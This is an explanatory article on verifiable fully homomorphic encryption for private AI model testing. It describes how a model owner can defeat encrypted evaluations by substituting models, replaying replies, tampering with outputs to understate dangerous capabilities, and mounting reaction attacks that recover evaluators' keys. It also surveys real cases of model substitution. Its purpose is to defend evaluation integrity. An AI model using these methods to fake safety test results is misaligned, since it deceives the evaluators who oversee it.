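# Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption and the Integrity of Encrypted Model Evaluation

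## Encrypted computation, proofs and commitments

Verifiable fully homomorphic encryption is a family of cryptographic methods for computing on encrypted data so that whoever receives the result can check that it was computed correctly. It combines two older tools, fully homomorphic encryption (FHE) and proof systems. FHE lets someone compute on data they cannot read. The result is also encrypted, and only the holder of the key can read it. A proof system lets whoever carried out a computation convince someone else that they did it correctly, without the other person repeating it. One use for the combination is testing AI models, where the tester and the developer may both have information to keep secret.

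### The evaluator and the model owner

The evaluator holds secret test questions, and the model owner holds the secret weights, the numbers a model acquires in training. Rajore, Chandran and colleagues (2024) describe *TRUCE*, a private benchmarking system from Microsoft Research India. They write M for the model's architecture, which both sides usually know, w for its weights and x₁ to xₜ for the test inputs. The evaluator wants M(w, xᵢ) for every input, to compare it with the right answer and count the matches.

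Test questions lose their value once a model has trained on them, and merely running a test can leak it. Rajore and colleagues cite a survey which found that researchers had exposed about 4.7 million samples from 263 benchmarks to OpenAI by running them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Mutual secrecy also keeps the evaluation fair. *Turning Lemons into Peaches using Secure Computation* (2018), an early treatment of the problem, argued that it prevents the model's owner from training to the test and the evaluator from tailoring a test to make that model fail, though the evaluator could still choose a generally hard test.

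With FHE, the evaluator generates the keys, encrypts the questions and sends the ciphertexts to the model's owner, keeping the secret key. The owner runs the model on the ciphertexts on its own machine, using unencrypted weights, and sends back encrypted answers. The evaluator then decrypts and marks them. Cryptography papers call the evaluator the client and the owner the server. The roles can also be reversed, and *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (2025) describes tests in which the evaluator never sees the model's parameters unencrypted.

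Secure multi-party computation is an alternative to FHE in which the two sides exchange masked messages throughout the calculation. Rajore and colleagues used it to run the 7-billion-parameter model Llama 2. Each test item took about 12 seconds, which is tolerable, but the 5,153 items required some 199,000 gigabytes of traffic, or nearly 39 gigabytes each. FHE needs only one message in each direction, but it requires much heavier computation on the owner's side.

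### Ciphertexts, noise and depth

Some schemes allow only additions on encrypted data, or only multiplications. Others allow both, but only a limited number of times. *A Survey on Private Transformer Inference* (2024) calls the first kind partially homomorphic and the second somewhat homomorphic, and uses "fully" for schemes that put no limit on the type or number of operations. Together, addition and multiplication can compute any polynomial on whole numbers and perform any computation on single bits. Craig Gentry published the first fully homomorphic construction in 2009.

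In most modern schemes a ciphertext is a pair of polynomials. Both live in the ring

R_q = Z_q[X]/(X^N + 1),

which is less forbidding than it looks. An element of R_q is a polynomial with N coefficients, each a whole number modulo q (after every operation one keeps only the remainder on division by q). Whenever a multiplication produces X^N, one replaces it with −1, so that polynomials never grow longer. With N = 2, for instance, (1 + 2X)(3 + X) = 3 + 7X + 2X², and since X² = −1 this is 1 + 7X.

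Ko (2025), in *The Beginner's Textbook for Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, gives the encryption formula. The secret key is a polynomial S with coefficients −1, 0 or 1. The message is a polynomial M with coefficients modulo a much smaller number t. To encrypt, the evaluator draws a random polynomial A and a polynomial E of small random errors, the noise, and computes

B = A·S + Δ·M + E, where Δ is q/t, rounded down.

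The ciphertext is the pair (A, B). Anyone who knows S can subtract A·S from B, which leaves Δ·M + E, and then remove the noise E by rounding each coefficient to the nearest multiple of Δ. This works as long as every coefficient of E is smaller than Δ/2 in magnitude. Beyond that limit, a coefficient can round to the wrong multiple, and decryption returns a wrong answer with no warning. The noise is necessary because otherwise anyone could use linear algebra to recover S from a handful of ciphertexts. Adding it makes finding S an instance of Ring Learning With Errors, a problem nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

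A large q leaves more room for noise, but for a given N it also makes the key easier to find, so q and N have to rise together. The table follows *Security Guidelines for Implementing Homomorphic Encryption* (Bossuat, Cammarota and colleagues, 2024), which calculates the largest q for each N at which breaking the encryption takes at least as much work as searching for a 128-bit key. The last column gives the ciphertext size, calculated as two polynomials with N coefficients each. Real ciphertexts are somewhat smaller, because part of q goes to auxiliary keys.

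| N (coefficients) | Largest q, in bits | Ciphertext size, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 8,192 | 214 | 0.4 MB |
| 16,384 | 430 | 1.8 MB |
| 32,768 | 868 | 7.1 MB |
| 65,536 | 1,747 | 28.6 MB |

A ciphertext can hold only a limited amount of noise, and homomorphic operations differ greatly in how much they add. Adding a known number to a ciphertext leaves the noise unchanged, while adding two ciphertexts adds their noises. Multiplying a ciphertext by a known number multiplies the noise by that number, and multiplying two ciphertexts together increases the noise most. Noise growth therefore depends mainly on the multiplication depth, the longest chain of multiplications in which each uses the previous result. For example, computing x⁸ by repeated squaring has depth 3. Bossuat and colleagues list sample settings with N = 16,384 that allow a depth of 8 or 10, depending on the scheme. A neural network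 with dozens of layers soon exceeds that depth.

Ciphertext maintenance is the collective name for operations that keep a ciphertext usable without changing the message inside. Relinearisation reduces the ciphertext's size after a multiplication. The product of two pairs is a triple, because a term in S² appears, and the evaluator reduces it to a pair using an encrypted copy of S² that the owner supplies. Modulus switching scales the whole ciphertext, including its noise, down to a smaller q. The noise stays about as large in proportion to the message, but because it is smaller in absolute terms, the next multiplication increases it less.

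Bootstrapping removes the noise that has accumulated in a ciphertext. The owner uses an encrypted copy of the secret key to run the decryption formula homomorphically, which produces a new ciphertext of the same message without that noise. Viand, Knabenhans and Hithnawi (2023), in *Verifiable Fully Homomorphic Encryption*, wrote that applications usually avoid bootstrapping because it requires so much computation. Instead, they fix the depth in advance and choose parameters large enough to complete the computation (the "levelled" mode). That judgement is becoming outdated. *TUTTI* (2026) reports bootstrapping in under 3 milliseconds on an ordinary processor for CKKS, one of the main schemes.

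Those schemes differ mainly in the kind of number they handle, as *Detecting and Understanding Vulnerabilities in Fully Homomorphic Encryption Frameworks* (2026) sets out for three of them:

- BFV and its close relative BGV suit exact arithmetic on whole numbers, with many values packed into one ciphertext.
- CKKS suits approximate arithmetic on real numbers, also packed, which makes it the natural choice for machine learning.
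- TFHE suits logic on bits and small numbers, and can apply any function from a lookup table while it bootstraps.

CKKS results are approximate because decryption leaves some of the noise in them as another small rounding error, whereas BFV rounds the noise away.

### A small example by hand

Let the polynomials shrink to single numbers, so that a ciphertext is a pair (a, b), and take q = 256 and t = 16. Then Δ = 16, and decryption works while the noise stays below 8. The evaluator's secret key is s = 7. (A real key has thousands of coefficients, and a real q hundreds of bits.)

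The evaluator's secret input is the vector (2, 3). For the first entry, the evaluator draws a = 50 and noise 1, and computes b = 7×50 + 16×2 + 1 = 383, which is 127 modulo 256. For the second, the evaluator draws a = 101 and noise 2, and computes b = 7×101 + 16×3 + 2 = 757, which is 245 modulo 256. The owner receives (50, 127) and (101, 245).

The owner's secret weights are (3, 2). The owner multiplies each ciphertext by its weight and adds the results:

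3×(50, 127) + 2×(101, 245) = (352, 871), which is (96, 103) modulo 256.

The evaluator decrypts by computing 103 − 7×96 = −569, which is 199 modulo 256. The nearest multiple of 16 is 192 = 16×12, so the answer is 12, which matches 2×3 + 3×2 = 12. A layer of a neural network consists largely of sums like this one.

The remainder, 199 − 192 = 7, is the noise, which equals three times the first error plus twice the second. It is within one unit of the limit. With weights (3, 3), the noise would have reached 9, and decryption would have returned 0 instead of the correct answer, 15.

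The evaluator in this example can also recover the owner's weights. The evaluator chose the original errors, 1 and 2, and so knows that w₁ + 2w₂ = 7 as well as that 2w₁ + 3w₂ = 12, which is enough to solve for both weights. Encryption protects the evaluator's queries, but an owner who wants to hide the weights must also keep the noise in the returned ciphertext from revealing them. Viand and colleagues mention two ways to do this, bootstrapping the ciphertext or adding a large amount of new noise to mask the old noise.

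### The honest-but-curious assumption

Suppose the owner adds 16 to the second number of (96, 103) before returning it. The evaluator decrypts (96, 119) and gets 13 instead of the true answer, 12. The owner needed no key to do this and never learned the true answer. The noise is still 7, so the evaluator cannot detect the change from the noise.

A ciphertext is malleable if someone without the key can change it into a different valid ciphertext. Cryptographers work hard to prevent this in ordinary encryption, but FHE requires it because homomorphic computation consists of such changes. Bossuat and colleagues explain why a better design cannot remove malleability. In the strongest standard test of an encryption scheme, the attacker gets a ciphertext to crack and can have any other ciphertext decrypted. If the scheme is homomorphic, the attacker can add an encryption of zero to the original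 ciphertext, which produces a different ciphertext containing the same message, and have that decrypted. FHE is therefore usually held to a weaker standard, under which the attacker can have any message encrypted but no ciphertext decrypted.

That standard fits an honest-but-curious server, which follows the protocol but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. Virtually all FHE schemes and applications rest on this assumption, according to Viand and colleagues. The most efficient multi-party systems do too, and Rajore and colleagues say that theirs is one of them. Knabenhans, Viand and colleagues (2024), in *vFHE*, accept the assumption where law, contract or reputation backs it up. It is a strong assumption in a model test, because the owner has a stake in the score and the encryption does not force the owner to run the agreed model, or any model. A secure connection does not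 solve this, since it keeps out only third parties. An ordinary signature or authentication tag on the ciphertexts does not work either, because a tag that rejects every alteration also rejects the computation the evaluator asked for. The evaluator needs a check that accepts the agreed alterations and rejects all others.

### SNARKs

Knabenhans and colleagues consider a SNARK, a "succinct non-interactive argument of knowledge", the most flexible way to do that. In a SNARK, a prover tries to convince a verifier that a public statement is true. The prover holds a witness, the private information that makes the statement true.

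Suppose a prover claims to know two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is the public number 391. The witness is the pair 17 and 23. The prover could reveal the pair, but a SNARK lets the prover instead send a short string that the verifier can check quickly and without further help from the prover. Anyone can factor 391, so such a proof is useful only for much larger numbers, such as those with hundreds of digits. Before creating the proof, the prover has to express the statement as equations that the proof system can handle, a step called arithmetisation. This example needs only one multiplication, p × q = 391, but a model running on ciphertexts needs an enormous number of equations.

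A proof system is sound if a cheating prover has only a negligible chance of getting a false statement accepted. Fiore (2024), in *Zero-Knowledge Proofs for Verifiable Computation on Encrypted Data*, defines a false statement as one for which no witness exists. "Of knowledge" adds the stronger requirement that anyone who produces an acceptable proof actually has a witness. Soundness alone is not enough in the example, because 391 has two factors whether or not the prover has found them. Zero knowledge protects the prover, because the verifier learns that the statement is true but nothing further about 17 or 23. A SNARK with this property is a zkSNARK. In Fiore's definition of "succinct", the time to check a proof depends on the size of the public statement but only on the logarithm of the size of the witness, so a witness a thousand times larger adds little to the verifier's work.

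In an encrypted test, the owner is the prover and the evaluator is the verifier. The public statement contains the encrypted questions, the encrypted answers and the architecture M, while the weights are part of the witness. The owner would prove that running M on those questions with weights the owner knows produces those answers.

### Commitments

Such a proof does not show which weights were used. To establish that, the owner needs a commitment, a short value that fixes a piece of data without disclosing it. The commitment must be binding, so that the owner cannot later claim it stood for different data, and hiding, so that nobody can work out the data from it.

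A common way to make a commitment is to use a cryptographic hash function, which turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. Nobody can find two files with the same fingerprint, so a bidder in an auction can commit to a bid by publishing its fingerprint and reveal the bid after the deadline. But the fingerprint hides very little. If bids are whole numbers from 1 to 1,000, a rival can hash all thousand and see which one matches. To prevent this, the bidder hashes the bid together with a long random number and reveals both after the deadline.

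Evaluators can also use commitments. *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024) suggests publishing a hash of a private benchmark, so that outsiders can check that two models were tested on the same questions without seeing the questions. A model owner commits to the weights before the test and never has to reveal them. The commitment becomes part of the public statement, and the zkSNARK must also prove that the computation used the committed weights.

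## How a model owner can cheat on an encrypted test

Without such a proof, the evaluator can decrypt the reply but cannot tell what computation produced it. Viand and colleagues observe that research on FHE integrity usually assumes that the client chooses the function and the server only runs it. In a model test, the owner supplies the weights and runs the computation, and so controls everything except the questions.

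### What encrypting the questions prevents

An owner who cannot read the questions cannot look up the answers, pay experts to write them or add the questions to the training data for the next model. Stored ciphertexts are useless without the key, although an owner can sometimes recover the key by sending malformed replies and observing how the evaluator reacts. The owner also cannot read its model's answers, and learns the score only when the evaluator discloses it.

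*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) describes benchmark evasion, in which a provider compares incoming prompts with known test questions, sends the matches to the advertised model and sends everything else to a cheaper one. Encryption prevents this comparison, but a model owner hardly needs it to recognize an encrypted test. Ordinary customers send plain text, so an encrypted request is almost certainly part of a test. The owner can therefore run one model for the whole test and sell another.

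Even treating questions differently from one another remains possible. Suppose the owner wants refusals to dangerous questions and normal answers to the rest. The owner can run a classifier homomorphically, which yields an encrypted value c, equal to 1 for a dangerous question and 0 for a harmless one. The owner then computes

c × (refusal) + (1 − c) × (model's answer),

which contains the refusal when c is 1 and the model's answer when c is 0. The owner never learns which questions were dangerous. This requires extra encrypted computation, so it would usually be cheaper to fine-tune a copy of the model to refuse such requests and use that copy throughout.

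### Four kinds of dishonest reply

The simplest way to cheat is to run a different model. In the worked example above, the evaluator's secret input was (2, 3), and the real model's weights (3, 2) gave the answer 12 with a remaining noise of 7. If the owner uses the weights (1, 3) instead, the reply is (97, 94), which decrypts to 11, also with a noise of 7. An evaluator who doesn't know the weights has no reason to expect 12 rather than 11.

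The same holds for full-sized models. A substitute with the same architecture performs the same operations in the same order, so the ciphertexts are the same size and the computation takes the same time. The decrypted answers are fluent and relevant because a real model produced them from the real questions. A smaller model would finish sooner, but the owner can wait before replying. It might also leave a different amount of noise, but an owner who wants to protect the weights has a legitimate reason to mask the noise.

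The owner can also skip the model altogether. Knabenhans and colleagues point out that a server can return a fresh encryption of an unrelated but plausible value. Many FHE schemes have a public key that lets anyone encrypt, so the owner can encrypt any answer it likes. On a four-option test, random choices score about 25%, which looks like a weak model's score. On a test of whether a model refuses dangerous requests, encrypting the same refusal every time gets a perfect score. The evaluator sees a well-formed ciphertext that decrypts to a sensible reply. Mixing in harmless or known-answer questions would expose random or fixed answers, but not a substitute model that answers those questions properly.

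A third option is to reuse an old result. Knabenhans and colleagues describe a server that runs the computation once and returns the same result to every later query. The evaluator decrypts a genuine model output that belongs to another question. The mismatch would be obvious in a free-text answer, but a "yes", a "C" or a risk score of 0.2 fits almost any question. The owner can add an encryption of zero to each copy so that the ciphertexts differ. Repeated tests are more vulnerable. If the evaluator sends the same questions in the same order under the same key, the owner can replay all the replies from the previous round, and every answer will fit its question even if the model has since changed completely.

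Finally, the owner can run the agreed model correctly and then change its output. A language model gives every possible next word a score, and the owner can add a constant to the scores of words that typically begin a refusal. The evaluator then sees the real model's style and knowledge, but more refusals than it would give.

Blind tampering like this can lower a score much more easily than it can raise one. Suppose a model answers 80% of four-option questions correctly. If the owner overwrites a random third of its answers with random choices, the score falls to about 62%, an ordinary result for a somewhat weaker model. To raise the score, the owner needs a stronger model, because the owner does not know which answers are wrong.

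A wrong answer does not prove bad faith. Knabenhans and colleagues note that a caching error anywhere in the software can return old results, that poor noise management can make a result meaningless, and that such mistakes are hard to distinguish from cheating.

In the reverse arrangement, the evaluator computes on encrypted weights and the owner holds the key, so the evaluator could falsify the result. The evaluator could run an easier or harder test than the agreed one, or encrypt an invented score, and the owner would see only a plausible number after decryption. The owner could then also cheat by misreporting that number.

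### Motives

A model's owner usually wants a high score on a commercial benchmark but often wants a low one on a safety test. If a high score on a test of hacking or virology would bring restrictions or delay a release, the owner gains by making the model look less capable than it is. Blind tampering works well for this, as does submitting a weaker model. On a refusal test, the owner gains by submitting a more cautious version than the one it sells.

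An owner who doesn't care about the score may still cheat to save money. FHE is so expensive for the server that, according to Knabenhans and colleagues, it creates an economic incentive to cut the computation short. A smaller model costs less to run and will usually do worse on a test of dangerous skills, so an owner can use one both to save money and to hide a capability.

In *Conan*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) complain that most research on private inference protects the data but neglects the possibility that a malicious server uses a low-quality model. Their system makes the server commit to a model and prove its accuracy before answering any queries.

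### Substitution in ordinary model services

The best evidence that providers substitute models comes from unencrypted services. Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* that customers of these services have no guarantee that the intended model produced an answer, even though they can read every answer they receive.

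Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, studied "shadow APIs", resellers that offer well-known models in regions the developers do not serve, without documenting how they get access. They found 17 such services in the code behind 187 academic papers. They then tested eight models on each of three services, using a tool that sends a fixed set of queries and matches the responses against a library of known models. In 11 of the 24 cases, the responses matched a model other than the one advertised. Two services selling GPT-5 returned text that most resembled the output of GLM-4-9B, a small open model.

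These matches are good evidence but not proof. When Zhang and colleagues tested the tool on endpoints whose models they knew, it wrongly flagged 3% of honest cases and missed 5% of substitutions. One endpoint sold as GPT-5-mini matched the larger GPT-5, so not every mismatch was a downgrade.

A substitute model can go unnoticed on a benchmark. The model one service offered as GPT-4o-mini matched Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. When Zhang and colleagues ran Qwen2.5-7B themselves on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, it scored 42.93%, too close to the official GPT-4o-mini's 44.61% to raise suspicion on its own. The gap was wider on competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3.33% and GPT-4o-mini 14.44%.

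Gemini-2.5-flash's responses matched the advertised model at all three resellers, but its accuracy there on medical exam questions was about 37%, compared with 83.82% through Google's own service. The resold versions also appeared safer under an attack that disguises a harmful request by reversing its characters, with harmfulness scores of about 0.67, compared with 0.90 for the official model. Zhang and colleagues could not establish the cause, but they warn that safety results from such a service may understate the official model's risk.

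*Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways* (Lin, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined ten commercial gateways, which give customers access to several developers' models through one account. The researchers asked each model 55 questions five times and trained classifiers to recognise models by features such as accuracy, number of reasoning steps and formatting. The table gives the share of the 275 responses that the classifier attributed to the advertised model.

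| Advertised model | Developer's own service | Best gateway | Worst gateway | Gateways tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98.18% | 95.27% | 46.91% | 10 |
| GPT-5 | 97.09% | 97.09% | 13.09% | 9 |
| Gemini-2.5-pro | 96.00% | 96.00% | 54.91% | 6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.0 | 97.09% | 97.09% | 58.18% | 6 |

The best gateways were about as recognisable as the developers' own services, so resale alone does not explain the low figures. If a gateway sent only some requests to another model, one would expect an intermediate figure such as 55%, but Lin and colleagues could observe only the responses, not the routing.

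Partial substitution is hard to catch. *API-TAIL* (2026) describes a method that measures how surprising each response would be if the advertised model had written it, and counts the outliers. Its evaluation used 143,955 responses, including some from 26 endpoints that the study treated as honest. When a substitute wrote a tenth of the answers, the method caught the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, using 200 requests. But in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, it never caught a 10% substitution, even with 400 requests.

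Small modifications can be even harder to detect. Cai and colleagues trained classifiers to distinguish the text of four models from that of their quantised versions, which store the weights less precisely to save memory. Accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than chance. More sensitive tests also react to harmless differences. Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, identified models by the biases in the random numbers they generate. Their method flagged 14 of 15 pairs of providers offering the same model. The researchers attribute this to differences in quantisation and low-level processor code.

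All these methods also need a reference for comparison, which an evaluator testing a secret model doesn't have. *API-TAIL* requires the advertised model's weights, while the methods of Lin and colleagues and of Zhang, Zhang and Qin require responses from a trusted copy of the model.

### Special versions on a leaderboard

Developers have also submitted special versions of their models for testing. The best-known case involved Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard run by LMArena on which people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In April 2025, Meta announced Llama 4 Maverick and reported a score of 1417 for an "experimental chat version", enough for second place. Meta released a different version to the public. When LMArena tested that version, it ranked 32nd, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025).

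LMArena said that Meta had customised the experimental version to appeal to human voters and should have made this clearer. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons, in which the model tended to give long, heavily formatted answers with many emoticons. Meta did use the word "experimental", and its head of generative AI denied that the company had trained on test sets. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, later told the *Financial Times* that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. But LeCun also said he had had almost no involvement in Meta's language models since the first Llama.

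Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, analysed data covering two million Arena comparisons and 243 models. They found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in one month before the Llama 4 release. Because scores vary by chance, a developer who tests many variants and publishes only the best result will tend to get a higher score even if all the variants are equally good. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard. LMArena rejected their charge of favouritism in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*, saying that any developer may submit as many variants as capacity allows and that the policy had been public since March 2024. Encryption doesn't prevent this kind of selection, because if an evaluator discloses the score of each secret variant, the owner can still choose which one to publish.

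The leaderboard, now called Arena, has since tightened its rules. The April 2026 version requires a developer to confirm in writing that the model it submits before release is identical to the one it intends to release, and Arena removes the model if the two turn out to differ. Arena can check the confirmation by testing the released model, as it did with Maverick, but if the owner never releases the model, the evaluator has no public version to test.

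## How dishonest computation can leak secret data

A dishonest reply can expose the test questions as well as falsify the score. The owner already holds the encrypted questions and needs only the evaluator's secret key to read them. The evaluator decrypts every reply with that key, so the owner can send a malformed reply whose decrypted result depends on the key. Anything the evaluator then reveals about the result may also reveal part of the key. According to Viand and colleagues, researchers have developed practical attacks like this on all the major FHE schemes.

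### Replies that decrypt to the key

The simplest attack, which Viand and colleagues credit to Chenal and Tang, works on BV, a forerunner of BGV. A BV ciphertext is a pair (c₀, c₁). To decrypt it, the evaluator computes c₀ + c₁·S modulo q and takes the remainder on division by t. In an honest ciphertext, the terms containing the key S cancel and the noise is a multiple of t, so the remainder is the message. But if the owner returns the pair (0, 1), the evaluator computes 0 + 1·S, which is the key itself. If the evaluator then shows the owner the decrypted result, the owner learns the key.

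The small scheme worked by hand earlier has the same weakness. Its key was 7, and decryption computed b − 7a modulo 256 and rounded the result to the nearest multiple of 16. For the pair (a, b) = (240, 0), this gives −1,680, which is 112 modulo 256, or 16×7. The pair therefore decrypts to 7, the key.

*Danger of using fully homomorphic encryption* (2019) describes a similar attack that recovers a BFV key from a single decrypted reply. It concludes that only the party whose data is encrypted may learn anything about the decrypted result.

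The owner can easily spot a pair like (0, 1), but the evaluator can disguise it by adding an encryption of zero, which makes the pair look random without changing what it decrypts to. The evaluator also already has ciphertexts that contain key material, because the owner has to supply evaluation keys for ciphertext maintenance. In BGV, for example, the relinearisation key is a valid encryption of S². Viand and colleagues point out that a server could return it in place of a result and learn S² if the client disclosed the decryption.

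### Learning the key from reactions

Few evaluators would show the owner raw decrypted results, but the owner may be able to learn about the key just from knowing whether decryption worked. A reaction oracle is any visible behaviour of the evaluator after decryption that reveals something about the key, such as an error message or a request to rerun an item.

Suppose the key is a single number s, equal to −1, 0 or 1 (the usual values for each coefficient of a real key), and the noise limit is still 8. The owner takes a valid ciphertext (a, b) with very little noise and returns (a − 12, b). Decryption now produces the original value plus 12s. If s is 0, the evaluator still gets a sensible answer. If s is 1 or −1, the added 12 or −12 exceeds the noise limit and garbles the message. An owner who can tell whether the evaluator was satisfied therefore learns whether s is 0. If it isn't, the owner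 sends (a − 12, b − 12), which adds 12(s − 1). That is 0 if s is 1 and −24 if s is −1, so the evaluator's next reaction reveals the sign of s.

With a real key, changing A in this way affects all the coefficients at once. Bian, Choe and colleagues (2026), in *Reaction Attack on CKKS Deployments with Asymptotically Optimal Query Complexity*, show how to isolate one coefficient in CKKS:

1. The owner subtracts Δ from the A part of the evaluator's public key, which turns the public key into an encryption of the secret key.
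2. With a standard operation used in bootstrapping, the owner moves each key coefficient into its own slot, one of the positions in which a ciphertext stores packed numbers.
3. The owner multiplies the chosen slot by 4 and all the others by 0, then adds a fresh encryption of zero so that no two replies look alike.

The evaluator in this attack checks that every decrypted number lies between −1 and 1. If the chosen coefficient is 0, all the slots are close to 0 and the reply passes. If the coefficient is 1 or −1, one slot contains 4 or −4 and the reply fails. The attacker then uses another reply to determine the sign, as in the small example.

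Bian and colleagues recovered the full key in every trial, and the table gives the average number of reactions they needed. In a "uniform" key, each coefficient is equally likely to be −1, 0 or 1. A sparse key is mostly zeros, so one reaction can test many coefficients together.

| N (coefficients) | Type of key | Reactions needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4,096 | Uniform | 6,832 |
| 16,384 | Uniform | 27,313 |
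| 65,536 | Uniform | 109,232 |
| 4,096 | Sparse, 64 non-zero | 598 |
| 65,536 | Sparse, 128 non-zero | 1,801 |

The attack on a uniform key took 30 seconds on one processor core for N = 4,096 and 142 minutes for N = 65,536. For sparse keys, the reactions reveal only which coefficients are non-zero, and a separate calculation on the public key finds the signs. That calculation took about 25 minutes for a key with 128 non-zero coefficients.

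Reaction attacks also work on other schemes. *Side Channel Analysis in Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) describes one in which the server disturbs ciphertexts by varying amounts and uses the client's error reports to find the exact noise in each. The attack recovered a TFHE key after 19,838 queries and a key for the related scheme FHEW after 7,565. Such attacks send the client many nearly identical ciphertexts, which a careful client could notice. The replies in Bian and colleagues' attack lack this pattern, and the owner can even add them to genuine model outputs.

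The attack works only if the evaluator decrypts whatever the owner sends, checks the result and then acts differently depending on the outcome. It also requires the public keys for the operation in step 2. An evaluator would normally supply these for a large model, because such a model cannot run without bootstrapping.

### Why a proof of correct execution is not enough

One might expect a SNARK to stop all this, since a malformed reply is not the output of the agreed model. But the owner supplies the weights, and Viand and colleagues show that the freedom to choose them can be enough. They take the function

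f(x, w₁, w₂) = x·w₁ + w₂,

which is a basic step in a neural network, with x as the evaluator's encrypted input. If the owner sets w₁ = 0, the result is w₂ whatever the question was. The owner can then prove, truthfully, that the reply is the correct output of f for weights the owner knows. If the protocol accepts encrypted weights, w₂ can be a malformed ciphertext like the ones above.

Large unencrypted weights can also cause trouble by pushing the noise past its limit and garbling the answer, as (3, 3) did in the example worked by hand. Whether a given set of weights causes this failure depends on the random errors the evaluator drew during encryption, which protect the key. Viand and colleagues add that designers usually leave little spare room for noise, to save computation, so oversized weights will probably cause a failure. The proof must therefore also show that the weights lie within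 an agreed range.

### The extra weakness of CKKS

With CKKS, the key can leak even if the owner follows the protocol. In the worked example, the evaluator's encryption of 3 was (101, 245), with a noise of 2. Decryption gives 50 before rounding, and because CKKS leaves the noise in, the result is 50/16 = 3.125 instead of 3. An owner who sees this result can multiply it by 16 to recover 50, then solve 245 − 101s = 50 modulo 256 for the key, which must be s = 7.

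Li and Micciancio published this attack in 2021. *HE-OFT* (2026) notes that the attacker doesn't need to know the message. The usual remedy is noise flooding, in which the key holder adds fresh random noise to a decrypted value before releasing it. OpenFHE, an open-source FHE library, offers this, but *Fully Homomorphic Encryption for Statistical Modeling* (2026) cites later work showing that the protection can fail if someone chooses the settings for one computation and then runs another. A dishonest model owner can do this. Repeated queries also weaken the protection, because the added noise averages out.

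Exact schemes are safer but can still be attacked. *Relations Among New CCA Security Notions for Approximate FHE* (Brzuska, Canard and colleagues, 2025) cites attacks on exact schemes that work whenever decryption errors are frequent enough or an attacker can make them so.

### What an evaluator may reveal

In a model test, marks for individual items give the owner a particularly large number of reactions. A garbled answer gets marked wrong, so the owner can use each published mark to infer whether a reply decrypted properly. The benchmark that Rajore and colleagues ran had 5,153 items, nearly three times the 1,801 reactions that Bian and colleagues needed for a sparse key with N = 65,536. The owner would need some repeats, because a genuine answer can also be wrong. A total score reveals far less, at most about 12 bits because there are only 5,154 possible totals, while that sparse key contains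 about 1,460 bits.

Item marks can also leak the questions directly, even when every ciphertext is well formed. An owner could train a model to answer badly whenever a question mentions a particular pathogen, then infer from the marks which questions probably mentioned it. A proof would not catch this, because the owner did run the model.

Bian and colleagues recommend giving the same outward response whatever the check finds. Where that is impossible, they suggest limiting the number of reactions per key and watching for an unusual rate of failures. More noise would not help much, because noise large enough to hide a 4 in a slot that should stay between −1 and 1 would also ruin honest results. For a model test, their advice and the attacks above lead to these rules:

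- Keep decrypted outputs private, including transcripts and raw scores. If the owner must see something from a CKKS test, release only a final label such as "B" or "refused".
- Acknowledge every reply in the same way. Running a failed item again tells the owner that it failed, so an evaluator who expects failures should decide beforehand to run every item twice.
- Publish only a total, after the last reply has arrived. This also prevents the owner from adapting later replies to earlier results, which the attack on sparse keys requires.
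- Use a new key for each round of testing, so that the owner cannot combine small leaks from several rounds.
- If a test has to be aborted, retire the key. The abort is itself a reaction, but a retired key produces no more of them.

In the reverse arrangement, the owner holds the key and has to follow the same rules to protect the weights.

### Security against chosen ciphertexts

FHE schemes usually have to meet only the weaker standard of IND-CPA security, in which the attacker can have messages encrypted but not decrypted. The attacker chooses two messages, receives an encryption of one (the challenge), and must tell which one was encrypted. The scheme passes if no feasible attacker does noticeably better than guessing. IND-CCA1 security also lets the attacker have any ciphertext decrypted, but only before receiving the challenge. Brzuska and colleagues note that BFV, BGV, CKKS and TFHE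 all achieve IND-CPA but trivially fail IND-CCA1.

Viand and colleagues claimed in 2023 that adding a proof of correct execution to FHE, with checks on the server's inputs, would achieve IND-CCA1. Walter (2024) explains in *What Have SNARGs Ever Done for FHE?* why that was wrong and credits Manulis and Nguyen with discovering the error. The proof shows that the server ran the function correctly on some ciphertexts, but the attacker may have tampered with those ciphertexts first.

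Manulis and Nguyen, in *Fully Homomorphic Encryption Beyond IND-CCA1 Security* (2024), close the gap with a stronger notion, vCCA ("verified chosen-ciphertext attack"), which ties each result to the original encrypted inputs. In one version, the evaluator signs every ciphertext it creates, and the server must prove that it computed the function correctly and that every input had a valid signature. Their talk slides, *FHE Beyond IND-CCA1 Security*, show how this allows bootstrapping, which many had thought incompatible with IND-CCA1 because the server receives an encryption of the secret key. The evaluator leaves that encryption unsigned, so the server can use it for bootstrapping but cannot pass it off as an input.

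The basic vCCA definition covers only schemes that always decrypt correctly, which excludes CKKS. Brzuska and colleagues extend it to approximate schemes as vCCA-D. Their constructions start from a scheme that stays secure when an attacker sees decryptions of honestly computed results, so plain CKKS does not qualify. They warn that the constructions may be too inefficient for general use, although special classes of computation look more feasible.

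Walter proposes a more efficient alternative called semi-active security, or IND-SA. The client keeps a copy of the ciphertexts it sent and checks the server's proof against those copies, so signatures are unnecessary. An ordinary sound proof system is enough, whereas the constructions of Manulis and Nguyen require properties that most practical SNARKs lack. Walter's analysis covers only exact schemes in which the client does all the encrypting with a secret key. An evaluator could easily do all the encrypting, since it creates the questions itself and can store the ciphertexts.

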